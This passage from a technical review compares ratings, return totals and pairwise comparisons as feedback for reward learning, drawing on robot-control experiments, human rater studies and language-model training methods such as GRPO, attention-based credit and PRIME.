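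In Atari, Christiano and colleagues limited every reward to between −1 and 1, so the network had to predict little more than the sign of each reward. They did not limit rewards in the robot tasks, where relative size matters. Totals and comparisons still led to significantly different scores in Atari, but neither was consistently better. This fits the explanation by scale, since the disadvantage of totals disappeared along with the large differences in reward size. However, the games also differ from the robot tasks in many other ways, so the results don't isolate the effect of scale.

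Neither type of label contained errors, so this experiment provides little evidence about noise. The rest of the training procedure had also been developed for comparisons, and a method that handled the scale of the totals better might have reversed the result.

### Ratings on a ten-point scale

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested a return label with a fixed scale. They divided the range of segment returns into ten equal-width bands and rated each segment from 1 to 10 by its band. They then trained a network, using squared error, to predict rewards that add up to each segment's rating. For comparisons, they labelled the segment with the higher return as preferred, used the Bradley–Terry model, and left out pairs whose returns differed by less than 10% of a standard deviation.

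The tests covered six MuJoCo robots, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks. Each dataset contained 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps, taken from agents at different stages of training. Metz and colleagues trained the reward network once, kept it fixed, and then trained a new agent on its rewards. They repeated this with five datasets.

They found that other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the tasks, and conclude that this challenges the "presumed superiority of comparative feedback". However, they studied six kinds of feedback, including demonstrations and corrections, and don't say whether ratings or comparisons did better overall. The large disadvantage that Christiano and colleagues found for totals did not reappear. This may be because the ten-point scale keeps every label in the same narrow range. The much larger number of labels may also have helped, as may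 the fixed dataset, in which the returns do not rise as the agent improves.

When Metz and colleagues also reduced the number of labels, comparisons still did relatively well, while performance fell more with ratings. This agrees with the robot results of Christiano and colleagues, who used only 700 labels. But Metz and colleagues caution that they set the rating bands using the full dataset and then drew a smaller sample, which isn't the same as rating a small dataset from the start.

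Metz and colleagues generally got the best results, ahead of both ratings and comparisons, when they grouped similar state-action pairs into 10,000 clusters and gave the network each cluster's average reward. This is close to a reward for every step, so the network hardly has to work out which steps earned the reward. Its success suggests that much of the difficulty with the other labels comes from dividing one label among 50 steps. It isn't a practical substitute for them, since a person would have to judge thousands of isolated combinations of position, speed and action.

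A ten-point scale also starts at an arbitrary value, 1, so the fitted rewards of even the worst segment add up to a positive number. This encourages the agent to prolong its episodes. In some tasks, Metz and colleagues subtracted the running average from the rewards during training, which removes this effect.

They found only a weak relation between how closely the learned rewards matched the true ones and how well the agent did. The match was close for Ant, a four-legged robot, and worse for Humanoid, but the agent did poorly on Ant and came close to the expert's level on Humanoid. The agent's score can therefore differ between two labels because of how it learned or explored, even if both labels lead to equally accurate rewards.

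An early trial on HalfCheetah, which used feedback on single steps, also shows how much can depend on the implementation. Metz and colleagues compared single reward networks with ensembles, whose predictions they averaged. The ensemble raised the agent trained on comparisons to the level of one trained on the true reward, but it made the agent trained on ratings worse. In the same trial, they averaged the rewards learned from two kinds of feedback, and every pair that didn't include corrections did better than either kind alone. This supports combining kinds of feedback, but in the main experiments an average over all six matched the best single kind on HalfCheetah and was no better than a typical single kind on Walker2d.

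### The same noise in both labels

Metz and colleagues also added noise to every kind of feedback and controlled its level with a single number, β. For ratings, they drew a new value from a normal distribution truncated at 1 and 10, centred on the correct rating, with a standard deviation of 10β. For comparisons, they added noise to the segments' returns in the same way, with a standard deviation of β times the range of returns, and then compared the noisy returns.

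Even moderate values of β make the ratings very noisy. At β = 0.5, a rating in the middle of the scale has a standard deviation of about 2.5, compared with 2.6 for a number picked at random between 1 and 10. Cutting off the distribution also introduces a bias, because errors can only lower a rating at the top of the scale and raise one at the bottom.

| β | Average rating of a segment that deserves 10 | Average rating of a segment that deserves 1 | Gap between them |
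|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 0.25 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 4.4 | 2.1 |

The noise therefore doesn't have the zero average that least squares requires. At β = 0.5 it shrinks all gaps by a similar proportion, which mostly changes the unit of the rewards. At β = 0.1 it distorts the scale, because it halves the average gap between ratings of 10 and 9 but hardly changes the gaps in the middle of the scale.

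The effect of noise on comparisons depends on how far apart the returns are. If two segments have returns near the middle of the range that differ by 10% of it, noise at β = 0.1 reverses their order 24% of the time. If one return is a quarter of the way up the range and the other three quarters, the same noise reverses their order only about once in 5,000 comparisons. At β = 0.5, the order of this second pair is wrong 35% of the time.

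Noise made the rewards learned from ratings and from comparisons less accurate. In HalfCheetah and Walker2d, their match with the true rewards fell more than that of the cluster rewards. Part of this difference arises because the same β can add far more noise to the return of a 50-step segment than to the reward of a single step, since the range of the returns can be up to 50 times as large.

The agents often withstood noise surprisingly well, even when it had made the reward model much less accurate. With 10,000 labels, many of the errors can cancel out. In a few cases moderate noise improved the agent, most clearly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that the noise discouraged the network from relying on tiny differences between segments. These results come from three runs per noise level and vary between tasks. Metz and colleagues don't conclude that ratings withstand noise better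 than comparisons, or the reverse.

Their design also limits what such a test could show, because the simulated judge compares two segments by forming a noisy score for each and picking the higher one. This rules out the advantage that Shah and colleagues found in people's direct comparisons. To find the point at which noisy returns become worse than comparisons, an experiment would have to vary the noise in each separately.

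### Ratings that count only as an order

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses ratings but ignores the distances between them. Its method, R4, takes one trajectory from each rating class, predicts their returns and ranks the returns. The loss is the average squared difference between the predicted rank and the rating. Ordinary ranks jump when two returns change places, so R4 uses a smooth approximation of the ranks that lets gradient descent reduce the loss.

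In the three-step example (A = 1, B = 0, C = 2), suppose a rater gives AB, BC and AC ratings of 0, 1 and 2. If the model predicts returns of 3, 2 and 5, their ranks are 1, 0 and 2. Two of the ranks are off by 1, so the loss is 2/3. Any rewards that put the three returns in the right order reduce the loss to zero, including the true rewards and A = 0.2, B = 0, C = 2. Kharyal and colleagues prove more generally that, with error-free ratings and exact ranks, the rewards that minimize the loss are exactly those that give every trajectory in a higher class a higher return than every trajectory in a lower one.

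R4 thus learns from ratings which of two trajectories is better, as other methods do from comparisons, but it gets far more ordered pairs per answer. If a rater sorts 100 trajectories evenly into five classes, the ratings imply the order of 4,000 pairs, whereas 100 comparisons give the order of only 100. However, a wrong rating also affects many pairs. Rating a trajectory two classes too high reverses its order against all 20 trajectories in the class between, while a wrong comparison reverses a single pair.

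Kharyal and colleagues first compared R4 with an earlier rating method, RbRL, which pulls the predicted returns of all trajectories in a class towards the middle of a fixed band. Both methods learned from the same simulated ratings in three tasks, with five runs each. In every task, R4 led to significantly faster learning or a higher final return. Since the ratings were identical, this is good evidence that the way a method uses them matters.

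Another experiment tested R4 against RbRL and three methods that learn from trajectory comparisons, PEBBLE, SURF and QPA, on six simulated walking, running and standing tasks. The agents received labels during learning, again with five runs per method. R4 learned significantly faster than all the other methods in three of the six tasks and reached a significantly higher final return in four.

Each method had the same budget of answers, where an answer was one rating or one comparison, so the comparison methods needed a judge to watch twice as many trajectories. R4 achieved its results with about half the effort of the comparison methods if watching takes most of the judge's time, and with about the same effort if choosing an answer does.

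Some of R4's advantage could come from its labelling schedule, which collects more labels early in training, or its selection rule, which picks a mixture of promising and poor trajectories to rate. The other methods kept their usual procedures. Kharyal and colleagues tried R4's schedule on the other methods and found that they performed worse. In two of three tasks, R4 did about as well without the schedule or the selection rule. The ratings and the new loss therefore probably account for much of the improvement, though the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

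The simulated rater was also unusually helpful. At first it sorted poor trajectories into several classes, then merged these into a single low class as the agent improved. Because the program had access to every exact return, these changes never put a trajectory in the wrong class. When a person's standards change, however, their earlier and later ratings may no longer agree.

The experiments that put both labels on the same tasks can now be set side by side.

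| Experiment | Return label | How the learner used it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots | Exact total of a clip | Squared error | Comparisons much better |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | Total of rewards limited to between −1 and 1 | Squared error | No consistent winner |
| Metz and colleagues, ten tasks | Rating from 1 to 10 | Squared error | Comparisons not generally superior |
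| Kharyal and colleagues, six tasks | Rating class | Order only | Ratings as good or better |

Return labels did worst when the learner fit raw totals and best when it used only their order. The four experiments differ in many other ways, but the pattern suggests that the results depended heavily on how the learner handled the scale of the numbers. Exact totals did worse than comparisons in one experiment, and coarser ratings beat them in another, so the amount of information in the label cannot explain the differences.

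These tasks hardly reveal the drawback of learning only from how trajectories rank because, as Metz and colleagues note, chance plays little part in the MuJoCo robot simulations. In a task where the results of actions depend heavily on chance, R4 would have the same weakness as a learner given error-free comparisons.

### What computed labels leave out

In all these experiments, the return label and the comparison come from the same hidden reward, so they can conflict only if noise is added. But people may use different standards for the two, as RoboArena's evaluators seem to have done.

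A program's labels can also depend on things that a person cannot see. The standard MuJoCo rewards include a penalty for large joint forces, which Christiano and colleagues removed because the forces aren't visible in a video. An experiment that keeps such a penalty tests whether an agent can learn from labels that no human viewer could provide.

The simulated mistakes are simpler than real ones. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that their noise may underestimate human error, since people also press the wrong key or misunderstand a clip. At β = 0.1, their simulated judge almost never confuses two segments whose returns differ by half the range. By contrast, if people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, they get 5% of even the easiest comparisons wrong. Kharyal and colleagues add that human feedback often has systematic biases, which more labels would not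 remove.

In some simulators, different theories of what people judge produce nearly the same labels. Metz and colleagues also tried labels based on regret, measured against an expert agent, and in MuJoCo tasks these almost matched labels based on summed reward. A learner that assumes the wrong theory would therefore do well in those tasks, but it could fail in a game with rare rewards, where a clip may contain an excellent move and no points.

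Computed labels also require no human effort, so experiments that use them can't measure how long people take to give a rating or a comparison, or how consistent they are. The choice between the two kinds of label depends on these quantities. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of research from 2012 to 2024 on learning from comparisons, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with people other than their authors.

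## Studies with human raters

The studies of how often people make mistakes and how long they take when giving each kind of label are small, and at first sight they contradict each other.

### Typing a number or choosing between two items

Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each experiment had 100 participants, who earned 20 cents each and were randomly assigned one of two versions. In one version, they typed a number for every item, such as the distance between two cities. The other version showed the items in pairs and asked which had the larger number. To compare the two versions, Shah and colleagues converted the typed numbers into choices by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger. A tie counted as half an error.

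| Task | Errors, direct choice | Errors, typed numbers | Time, direct choice | Time, typed numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
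| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their percentages show how often participants disagreed with each other. Direct choices did better in all seven tasks, by 2 to 29 percentage points. Typed distances ordered the pairs barely better than chance. A habit of guessing too high can't explain this, because the same person gave both numbers and the habit would raise both.

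These error rates allow a rough check against the earlier calculation for many nearly equal items. In that calculation, comparisons gave better estimates than the same number of scores only if judging items side by side cut the noise variance of their difference by more than 36%. If the noise is normal and all gaps are the same size, the error rates imply a cut of 65% for circles and for piano notes, but only 28% for ages. If the gaps are normally distributed, the figure for ages rises to 46%. The cut is therefore well above the threshold for circles and piano notes, but whether it exceeds the threshold for ages depends on how the gaps are distributed.

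The times are medians for a whole task, and a task with pairs can require fewer answers. If the ten photographs appeared in five pairs, each choice took about 6 seconds and each typed age about 7, although choosing took less than half as long for the whole task. Pairing can at most halve the number of answers, so choosing must also have been faster per answer for distances and spelling, where typing took 3.6 times as long. In the other tasks, choosing may have been faster largely because it required fewer answers.

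Shah and colleagues then tested whether fewer mistakes lead to better estimates. They drew five participants at random from each version, estimated the true numbers from their answers, and repeated this 100 times. Before measuring the error, they rescaled the true and estimated numbers to run from −1 to 1. They also calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated.

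| Task | Squared error, choices | Squared error, typed | Rank correlation, choices | Rank correlation, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

Choices halved the squared error for distances. Typed numbers did slightly better on spelling, but the difference of 0.008 is much smaller than the variation between draws (standard deviation 0.12 for choices and 0.21 for typed numbers). Choices produced the better order in every task.

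The test used the same number of people for both versions and didn't account for the difference in time. Five people counting spelling mistakes took about 44 minutes in total, long enough for 18 people to do the version with pairs. But rescaling the estimates to a fixed range supplied the level and the unit, which comparisons can't provide, so a task that needs those would favour typed numbers more than this test did.

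### Choosing a class or watching two videos

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that rating clips was quicker than comparing them. They recruited 20 people to train simulated robots. Seven trained a two-legged robot called Cheetah to run, seven trained a swimmer, and six trained a one-legged hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips and 30 minutes comparing pairs, in random order. The clips lasted one or two seconds, and the ratings had only two classes.

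On average, participants gave 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. For Cheetah, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, which White and colleagues attribute mainly to pairs of very similar videos.

The results of White and colleagues conflict with those of Shah and colleagues partly because Shah and colleagues timed a whole set of items, whereas White and colleagues counted answers. Each comparison covers two clips, so 8.7 comparisons a minute cover 17.4 clips, more than the 14.0 covered by ratings. Per item judged, comparisons were faster on average in both studies, though not for Cheetah.

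Whether comparing two items is easier than judging each one separately depends on the task. Many people who can't give the distance between two cities as a number still know which of two distances is longer, but calling a clip good or bad doesn't require a number. Comparing two photographs or two circles takes only a glance, while comparing two videos means remembering one while watching the other, or looking back and forth between them, and searching for a difference when they are almost alike.

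Raters take much longer to compare trajectories when there is more to watch. In *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models* (2025), five people ranked 500 pairs of traffic simulations by how realistic they looked. A pair took 0.7 seconds on average with one road user in the scene, 9.8 seconds with 20 and 42.1 seconds with 80. The study had no ratings to compare with these times, but it shows that labelling speed on one task is a poor guide to speed on another.

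The earlier formulas give an estimate of the information per minute. If many clips have similar returns close to the border between good and bad, and the judge follows the same S-shaped curve with the same temperature for both kinds of label, a comparison provides twice as much information as a two-class rating. At the speeds that White and colleagues measured, comparisons then provide about a quarter more information per minute. This small difference would disappear if the judge were slightly more careful when rating single clips.

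The learned behaviour fits this estimate. Agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons for Cheetah, and as well or better for the swimmer. One participant's Cheetah ratings produced an agent with a final reward below −10, while most of the other runs ended above 20, so one person had a large effect on an average over seven. White and colleagues also looked at the three most successful participants in each task, and for them ratings consistently gave better results than comparisons. This is weaker evidence than the full comparison because these participants were selected by their results. One author also got better results with ratings on both robots, but with only one run per type of label and robot.

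No existing reward measures a backflip for the hopper, but it learned to do one with either ratings or comparisons as labels. White and colleagues thought the best backflip learned from ratings looked more like what they had wanted, though they were judging their own method from two selected videos.

In a questionnaire, participants said they found comparisons more demanding and difficult than ratings, and felt more insecure and discouraged when making them. They also thought they had done the task more successfully with ratings. But they liked the two methods equally, and one person preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

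Using more than two rating classes would probably have worked better. In a separate test with Cheetah, an author rated clips using two to eight classes, with three runs for each number of classes. Agents trained with three to seven classes did better than those trained with two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that people can attach a clear meaning to a handful of classes, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", but rate less consistently when there are too many.

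Their method also corrects for strict and generous raters. It ranks the clips by predicted return and sets the class boundaries so that each class contains as many clips as the rater assigned to it. If a rater calls 30 clips out of 100 good, the model treats the 30 with the highest predicted returns as good. Consistent strictness then does no harm, but a rater whose standard rises halfway through still causes errors. White and colleagues list fatigue and changing attention among the open problems.

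### How much raters agree

The user study by Kharyal and colleagues shows how differently people use a rating scale. Eight participants, seven of them with a background in computing, rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target (Reacher), a hopping robot (Hopper), or both. They could choose their own number of classes and add a lower one if a worse clip turned up later. They ended up with between 4 and 12 classes, some of which contained only one clip.

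Participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. Kharyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people value things the simulator's reward leaves out. The instructions may have contributed, because they told participants that slow, controlled movement was better than fast, unstable movement, and that staying near the target was better than reaching it several times. A rater who followed this advice could give different ratings to two clips with the same return. But careless rating would produce the same variation. Asking people to rate some clips a second time would show how much of it is chance.

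Kharyal and colleagues trained agents on 100 ratings from each participant, using their method, R4, and the earlier method of White and colleagues. R4 reached an average final return of −28 on Reacher and 1,410 on Hopper, compared with −45 and 724 for the earlier method. Agents trained on simulated ratings did only slightly better than those trained on human ratings, so the scatter in the human ratings had little effect on performance.

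A short calculation in their paper helps explain this. With noisy ratings, R4's loss is lowest when a trajectory's predicted rank equals its average rating, so random errors leave the order intact as long as better trajectories get higher ratings on average. The calculation does not account for R4 drawing one trajectory from each class at every training step. If a class contains only one trajectory, R4 draws it every time, and no other trajectory can average out a mistake in its rating.

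Participants reported a low workload, 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. None of them gave comparisons, so this doesn't show that ratings are easier than comparisons. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) later turned these ratings into pairwise preferences to train methods that need comparisons. This saves labelling time, but experiments by Shah and colleagues suggest that preferences derived from ratings contain more mistakes than direct comparisons would.

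Agreement on comparisons can be high if the criteria are clear. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), two people independently used written rubrics to choose the better of two software agent trajectories. On 51 pairs that tested whether an agent refuses unsafe requests, they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and if both people chose each side equally often, 0.86 means they agreed on 93% of the pairs. However, language models had already scored these trajectories and removed ambiguous or inconsistent pairs, so two people would probably agree less often on unfiltered pairs.

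Whether a judge may decline to answer also affects the error rate. Kharyal and colleagues encouraged participants to skip clips they felt unsure about. Taranovic and colleagues collected 500 comparisons for each of two robot tasks from ten people, none of them authors, and did not let them call a tie. A judge who sees no difference must then guess, and the guess looks the same in the dataset as a firm preference. The forced choices were still good enough for training. On a task in which a robot arm opens a door, the simpler version of their method significantly outperformed all rival methods.

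### Judging by regret

A consistent rater may still be judging something other than the sum of rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* argues that people judge a segment by its regret, its shortfall from the best available behaviour. If actions have predictable results,

regret = best return from the first state − (rewards in the segment + best return from the last state).

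The paper gives the example of two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip ends just before a bad crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for a scrape and 10 for a crash.

| | Car speeding towards the wall | Car escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards in the clip | 0 | −1 |
| Best return from the first state | 0 | −1 |
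| Best return from the last state | −10 | 0 |
| Regret | 10 | 0 |

A Bradley–Terry model that uses the sum of rewards predicts that a rater will choose the speeding car 73% of the time, because the clip doesn't include the crash. If the model uses regret instead, it predicts that the rater will choose the escaping car more than 99.99% of the time. Most people would surely choose the escaping car too.

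*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* reports that the regret model improved on summed reward, and *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) calls it a better model of true human preferences. This is evidence against summed reward, but it doesn't show that people work out the best possible behaviour. Anyone who considers where a clip starts and ends will fit the regret model better than the summed-reward model, even with only a vague idea of what could have been achieved.

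The second paper also asks what happens if people judge by regret but the learner treats the fitted numbers as ordinary rewards. With predictable results, the number it learns for a step is

reward + best return from the next state − best return from the current state.

This has the same form as the changes in potential that alter every complete return only by a fixed starting value, so the best policy is the same under these numbers as under the true rewards. The numbers are also much easier to learn from, because the rater has already done the credit assignment that the learner must do when given only a return label. In the example, the step that makes the crash unavoidable gets −10 immediately, and the crash itself gets 0.

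A rater with wrong ideas about what leads to success does less harm than one might expect, because the resulting errors can cancel. Suppose a rater thinks a robot with aligned prongs is almost certain to plug in the charger, when the push usually fails. Clips of the alignment get too much credit, and clips of a failed push get too little by the same amount, because the rater expected the push to succeed. These errors cancel over the whole attempt only if the labelled clips include the push and the rater judges it from the same expectation.

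The unknown overall level of the rewards is a greater danger. Under the regret model, every step of perfect behaviour is worth exactly 0, so fitted rewards that are even slightly too high encourage an agent to prolong its episodes.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains that the two theories make the same predictions if actions have predictable results and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the episode. The best possible return from the first state is then the same for both segments, and no reward remains to be earned after the last state. Comparing whole attempts from the same start therefore avoids the problem, but it requires longer videos. The equivalence also means that regret can't easily explain why RoboArena's evaluators preferred one of two runs with equal scores, since both runs started from nearly the same position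 and the evaluators watched them to the end.

If chance affects the results, the two theories differ even for whole attempts. A judge who goes by regret ignores luck and compares the decisions. This helps in learning a policy, because the luck in a measured return is noise that the learner would otherwise have to average out.

### Preferring the lower return

Cao and colleagues asked five volunteers to compare clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window. Each clip's return appeared above its video as a reference for difficult cases. They show a pair of clips with different returns and write that most volunteers chose the lower-return clip in such comparisons, explaining that a clip with a high return can look clumsy or indirect. They don't report how often this happened. But the volunteers could see the returns, so they can't simply have misjudged which clip scored higher.

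If the goal is the simulator's return, these choices are errors, and such errors can badly hurt performance. When Cao and colleagues reversed a random 10% of a simulated judge's answers in a similar task, one existing comparison method succeeded only 16% of the time. A preference for elegant movement shared by the raters would be worse than random mistakes in one respect, because more labels would reinforce it. Return labels are the safer choice if the only aim is to open the window.

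The other reading is that the return leaves out something people care about. The programmed reward for this task depends on how close the gripper is to the handle and the handle to its final position, with no term for smooth or direct movement. On this view, the volunteers supplied information that even an exact return label would lack. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, go further and note that a true reward function may not exist where people judge by taste and contradict themselves. An error rate then has no clear meaning, because there is no correct answer to compare their judgments with.

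Regret can explain why a person prefers the clip with the lower return, even if the person made no mistake and no reward is missing. Suppose that in one clip the gripper rests beside the handle and earns 1 point at each of ten steps, for a return of 10. In the other, it starts far away and heads straight for the handle, so its reward rises evenly from 0.1 to 1, for a return of 5.5. A person who wants the window open will still prefer the second clip, because the gripper in the first wasted ten steps in which it could have pulled the handle.

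Repeated labels can help explain why raters disagree with the return. If the same person often reverses a choice on seeing the pair again, much of the disagreement is noise. If several people independently choose the trajectory with the lower return and stick to it, random error is an unlikely explanation. Showing them complete attempts from the same starting position would then largely remove the effect of regret. If they still preferred the lower return, that would suggest that the programmed reward omits some quality of the behavior or that the raters share a bias. Deciding between these two explanations requires knowing what the robot is for.

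## Evidence from training language models

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The response is therefore a trajectory, and each token is an action. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds one token to it. Researchers often group tokens into larger steps, such as the lines of a mathematical solution. When a program checks the final answer, the return label is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. When a person picks the better of two responses, the choice is a trajectory comparison.

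The match is loose in one important way. A solution with nine correct lines and a mistake in the tenth fails just like one that is wrong throughout, so a pass is not a sum of rewards for good steps. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) also point out that an incorrect step can help by ruling out a dead end. A sum of step rewards can still reproduce any verdict, because the state contains everything written so far and a step's reward may depend on all of it. But two long responses rarely share many states, so the learner has to generalize between similar states, as in continuous control tasks.

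### The same credit for every token

Many systems learn no step rewards at all. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage,

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If two of eight responses pass, each passing response gets 1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. Training then raises or lowers the probability of every token in a response in proportion to that one number, so the correct steps in a failed solution become less likely along with the mistake.

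DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 without a process reward model, which scores intermediate steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it surprising that R1 didn't need one. According to the guide, the developers thought that checkable answers provide enough information and that a model can learn to exploit errors in step scores.

Uniform credit can still separate good steps from bad ones when responses overlap. Suppose four of the eight responses open with the same substitution, and these four include the two that pass. The substitution's advantages sum to 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58 = 2.3. If the other four share a different opening, its advantages sum to −2.3. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) builds on this effect. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

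### Spreading a preference score over tokens

Training a language model on human comparisons usually involves fitting a reward model to them with the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model gives each complete response one score. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces Attention Based Credit (ABC), which divides this score among the tokens in proportion to the last-layer attention weights that the reward model uses to compute it. If a three-token response scores 4 and the attention weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the tokens get 2, 1.2 and 0.8.

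The weights add up to 1, so each response's total reward is unchanged and the best policy stays the same, as with RUDDER. Chan and colleagues prove this differently, by treating the token rewards as changes in a potential. Their proof assumes that the current text determines the final score, but the score also depends on tokens not yet generated. The conclusion still holds because the totals match.

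All the weights are positive, so every token's reward has the same sign as the score, which Chan and colleagues list as a limitation of the method. As with the importance weights of Verma and Metcalf, a mistake can therefore earn a large positive reward, and the sign depends on the arbitrary level of the scores.

Chan and colleagues compared ABC with the usual method of giving a single reward at the end and with splitting the reward equally among all tokens. The table gives the average score during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

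| Task | Model | Reward at the end | Equal shares | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Replies to a single request | OpenLLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

Weighting the reward by attention clearly helped with the film reviews, where the score came from a sentiment classifier rather than from comparisons, but it made little difference to the summaries. For the replies, splitting the reward equally among tokens produced 0.66 of the 0.77 improvement, so most of the benefit came from giving the reward earlier rather than from identifying which tokens mattered. Another language model preferred ABC's replies to those from standard training 69% of the time, but that test didn't include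 the equal split.

Rewarding tokens before the end of the text mattered more for longer texts. When Chan and colleagues required reviews of 140–160 tokens, training with a single final reward often collapsed, while training with the reward split across tokens, either equally or by attention, stayed stable. They did little tuning, so better settings might have prevented some of the collapses.

*SCAR* (2025) argues that attention is only a rough guide to importance and uses Shapley values instead. A Shapley value measures how much the score changes on average when a piece of text is added to different combinations of the other pieces. These values can be negative, but computing them requires scoring many partial texts.

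### Step rewards from pass-or-fail labels

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, obtain token rewards by changing the form of the reward model. They start with two copies of a language model, keep one fixed as the reference (π_ref) and train the other (π_θ). The reward for a response y is

r(y) = β log(π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)),

where β is a positive constant. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits into a sum:

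r(y) = sum over tokens of β log(π_θ(token | earlier text) / π_ref(token | earlier text)).

Each term is the reward for one token. With β = 0.05, a token whose probability rises from 0.3 to 0.6 gets a reward of 0.035. Training needs only labels for whole responses. It can apply the S-shaped curve to r(y) to predict whether a response passes, or to the difference in r between two responses to predict the result of a comparison. *ARCA* (2026) describes Reinforced Token Optimization, which takes the same kind of ratio from preference data and uses it as a token reward.

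To see what the terms mean, write q for the sum of the token rewards so far. Since e^(r(y)/β) is just π_θ(y)/π_ref(y), averaging it over all the ways the reference model might finish the response gives

(ratio so far) × sum of [π_ref(rest) × π_θ(rest)/π_ref(rest)] = (ratio so far) × sum of π_θ(rest) = ratio so far,

because the probabilities of all possible endings add up to 1. Taking logarithms,

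q = β log(average of e^(r(y)/β)).

A token's reward is therefore the change in a kind of average of the final reward, much as in RUDDER.

This average is very optimistic when β is small. Suppose half of the possible endings have a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0. With β = 0.05, q is 0.97. If only 1% of the endings have a reward of 1, q is still 0.77, so a mistake that cuts the chance of success from 50% to 1% lowers q by only 0.2. Yuan and colleagues prove that q approaches the ordinary average reward for large β and the reward of the best possible ending for small β.

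Because next-token probabilities must add up to 1, there is also only one way to split a given set of total rewards across steps. A change in potential would normally move reward between steps without affecting any total, but here it would make the probabilities add up to something other than 1. The split therefore comes from the form of the model, and the outcome labels provide no evidence that it is the right one.

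The same rule limits how high the rewards can be. If the reference model solves an easy problem 90% of the time, training can't raise the total probability of correct solutions by more than a factor of 1/0.9. If each correct solution's probability rises by the same factor, each gets a reward of at most 0.005, and its predicted chance of passing is barely above 50%. The model is therefore better suited to comparing solutions to the same problem than to predicting whether a solution will pass.

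Yuan and colleagues trained such models on 33,000 math problems with eight solutions each. They tested each reward model by having three other models write up to 64 solutions to each of 500 problems and using the reward model to pick one solution per problem.

| Reward model | Average accuracy of the chosen solutions |
|---|---|
| Log-ratio, pairs of one pass and one failure | 50.4% |
| Log-ratio, single passes and failures | 48.4% |
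| The same, with equal numbers of each per problem | 49.0% |
| Step labels estimated by sampling (Math-Shepherd) | 47.8% |
| The untrained reference model's own probabilities | 45.8% |

A pair contains no information beyond its two pass-or-fail labels, so its advantage must come from how the learner uses them. Pairing cancels out the effect of the problem's difficulty, and the limit on the reward level may have made single labels less effective. But a pair requires both a passing and a failing solution to the same problem. With few solutions per problem, single labels did better, and they worked even with one solution per problem.

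The log-ratio model with single labels also needed about 1/39 as much computation as Math-Shepherd. Further training on step labels changed the average by less than half a point, but those labels were noisy. The test selects whole solutions, so it doesn't show that the token rewards identify the step where a solution went wrong.

### Using the token rewards in training

Cui and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, PRIME. After each batch of responses, PRIME updates the log-ratio model using the checker's verdicts, then adds the model's token rewards to the verdicts to train the policy. Starting from a model with 7 billion parameters, they compared PRIME with RLOO, which resembles GRPO and uses only the verdicts.

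After 240 training steps, PRIME averaged 41.0 on seven mathematics and coding tests and RLOO averaged 36.9, both up from 28.8 at the start. PRIME reached RLOO's final training reward in 40% of the steps. Each step took about 28% longer, so PRIME needed roughly half the time. The gap in test scores depends on when it is measured, since PRIME averaged 36.8 after 80 steps and 36.5 after 160. PRIME still led by 3.7% in a longer run of 800 steps, which makes it less likely that its lead at 240 steps came from a lucky stopping point.

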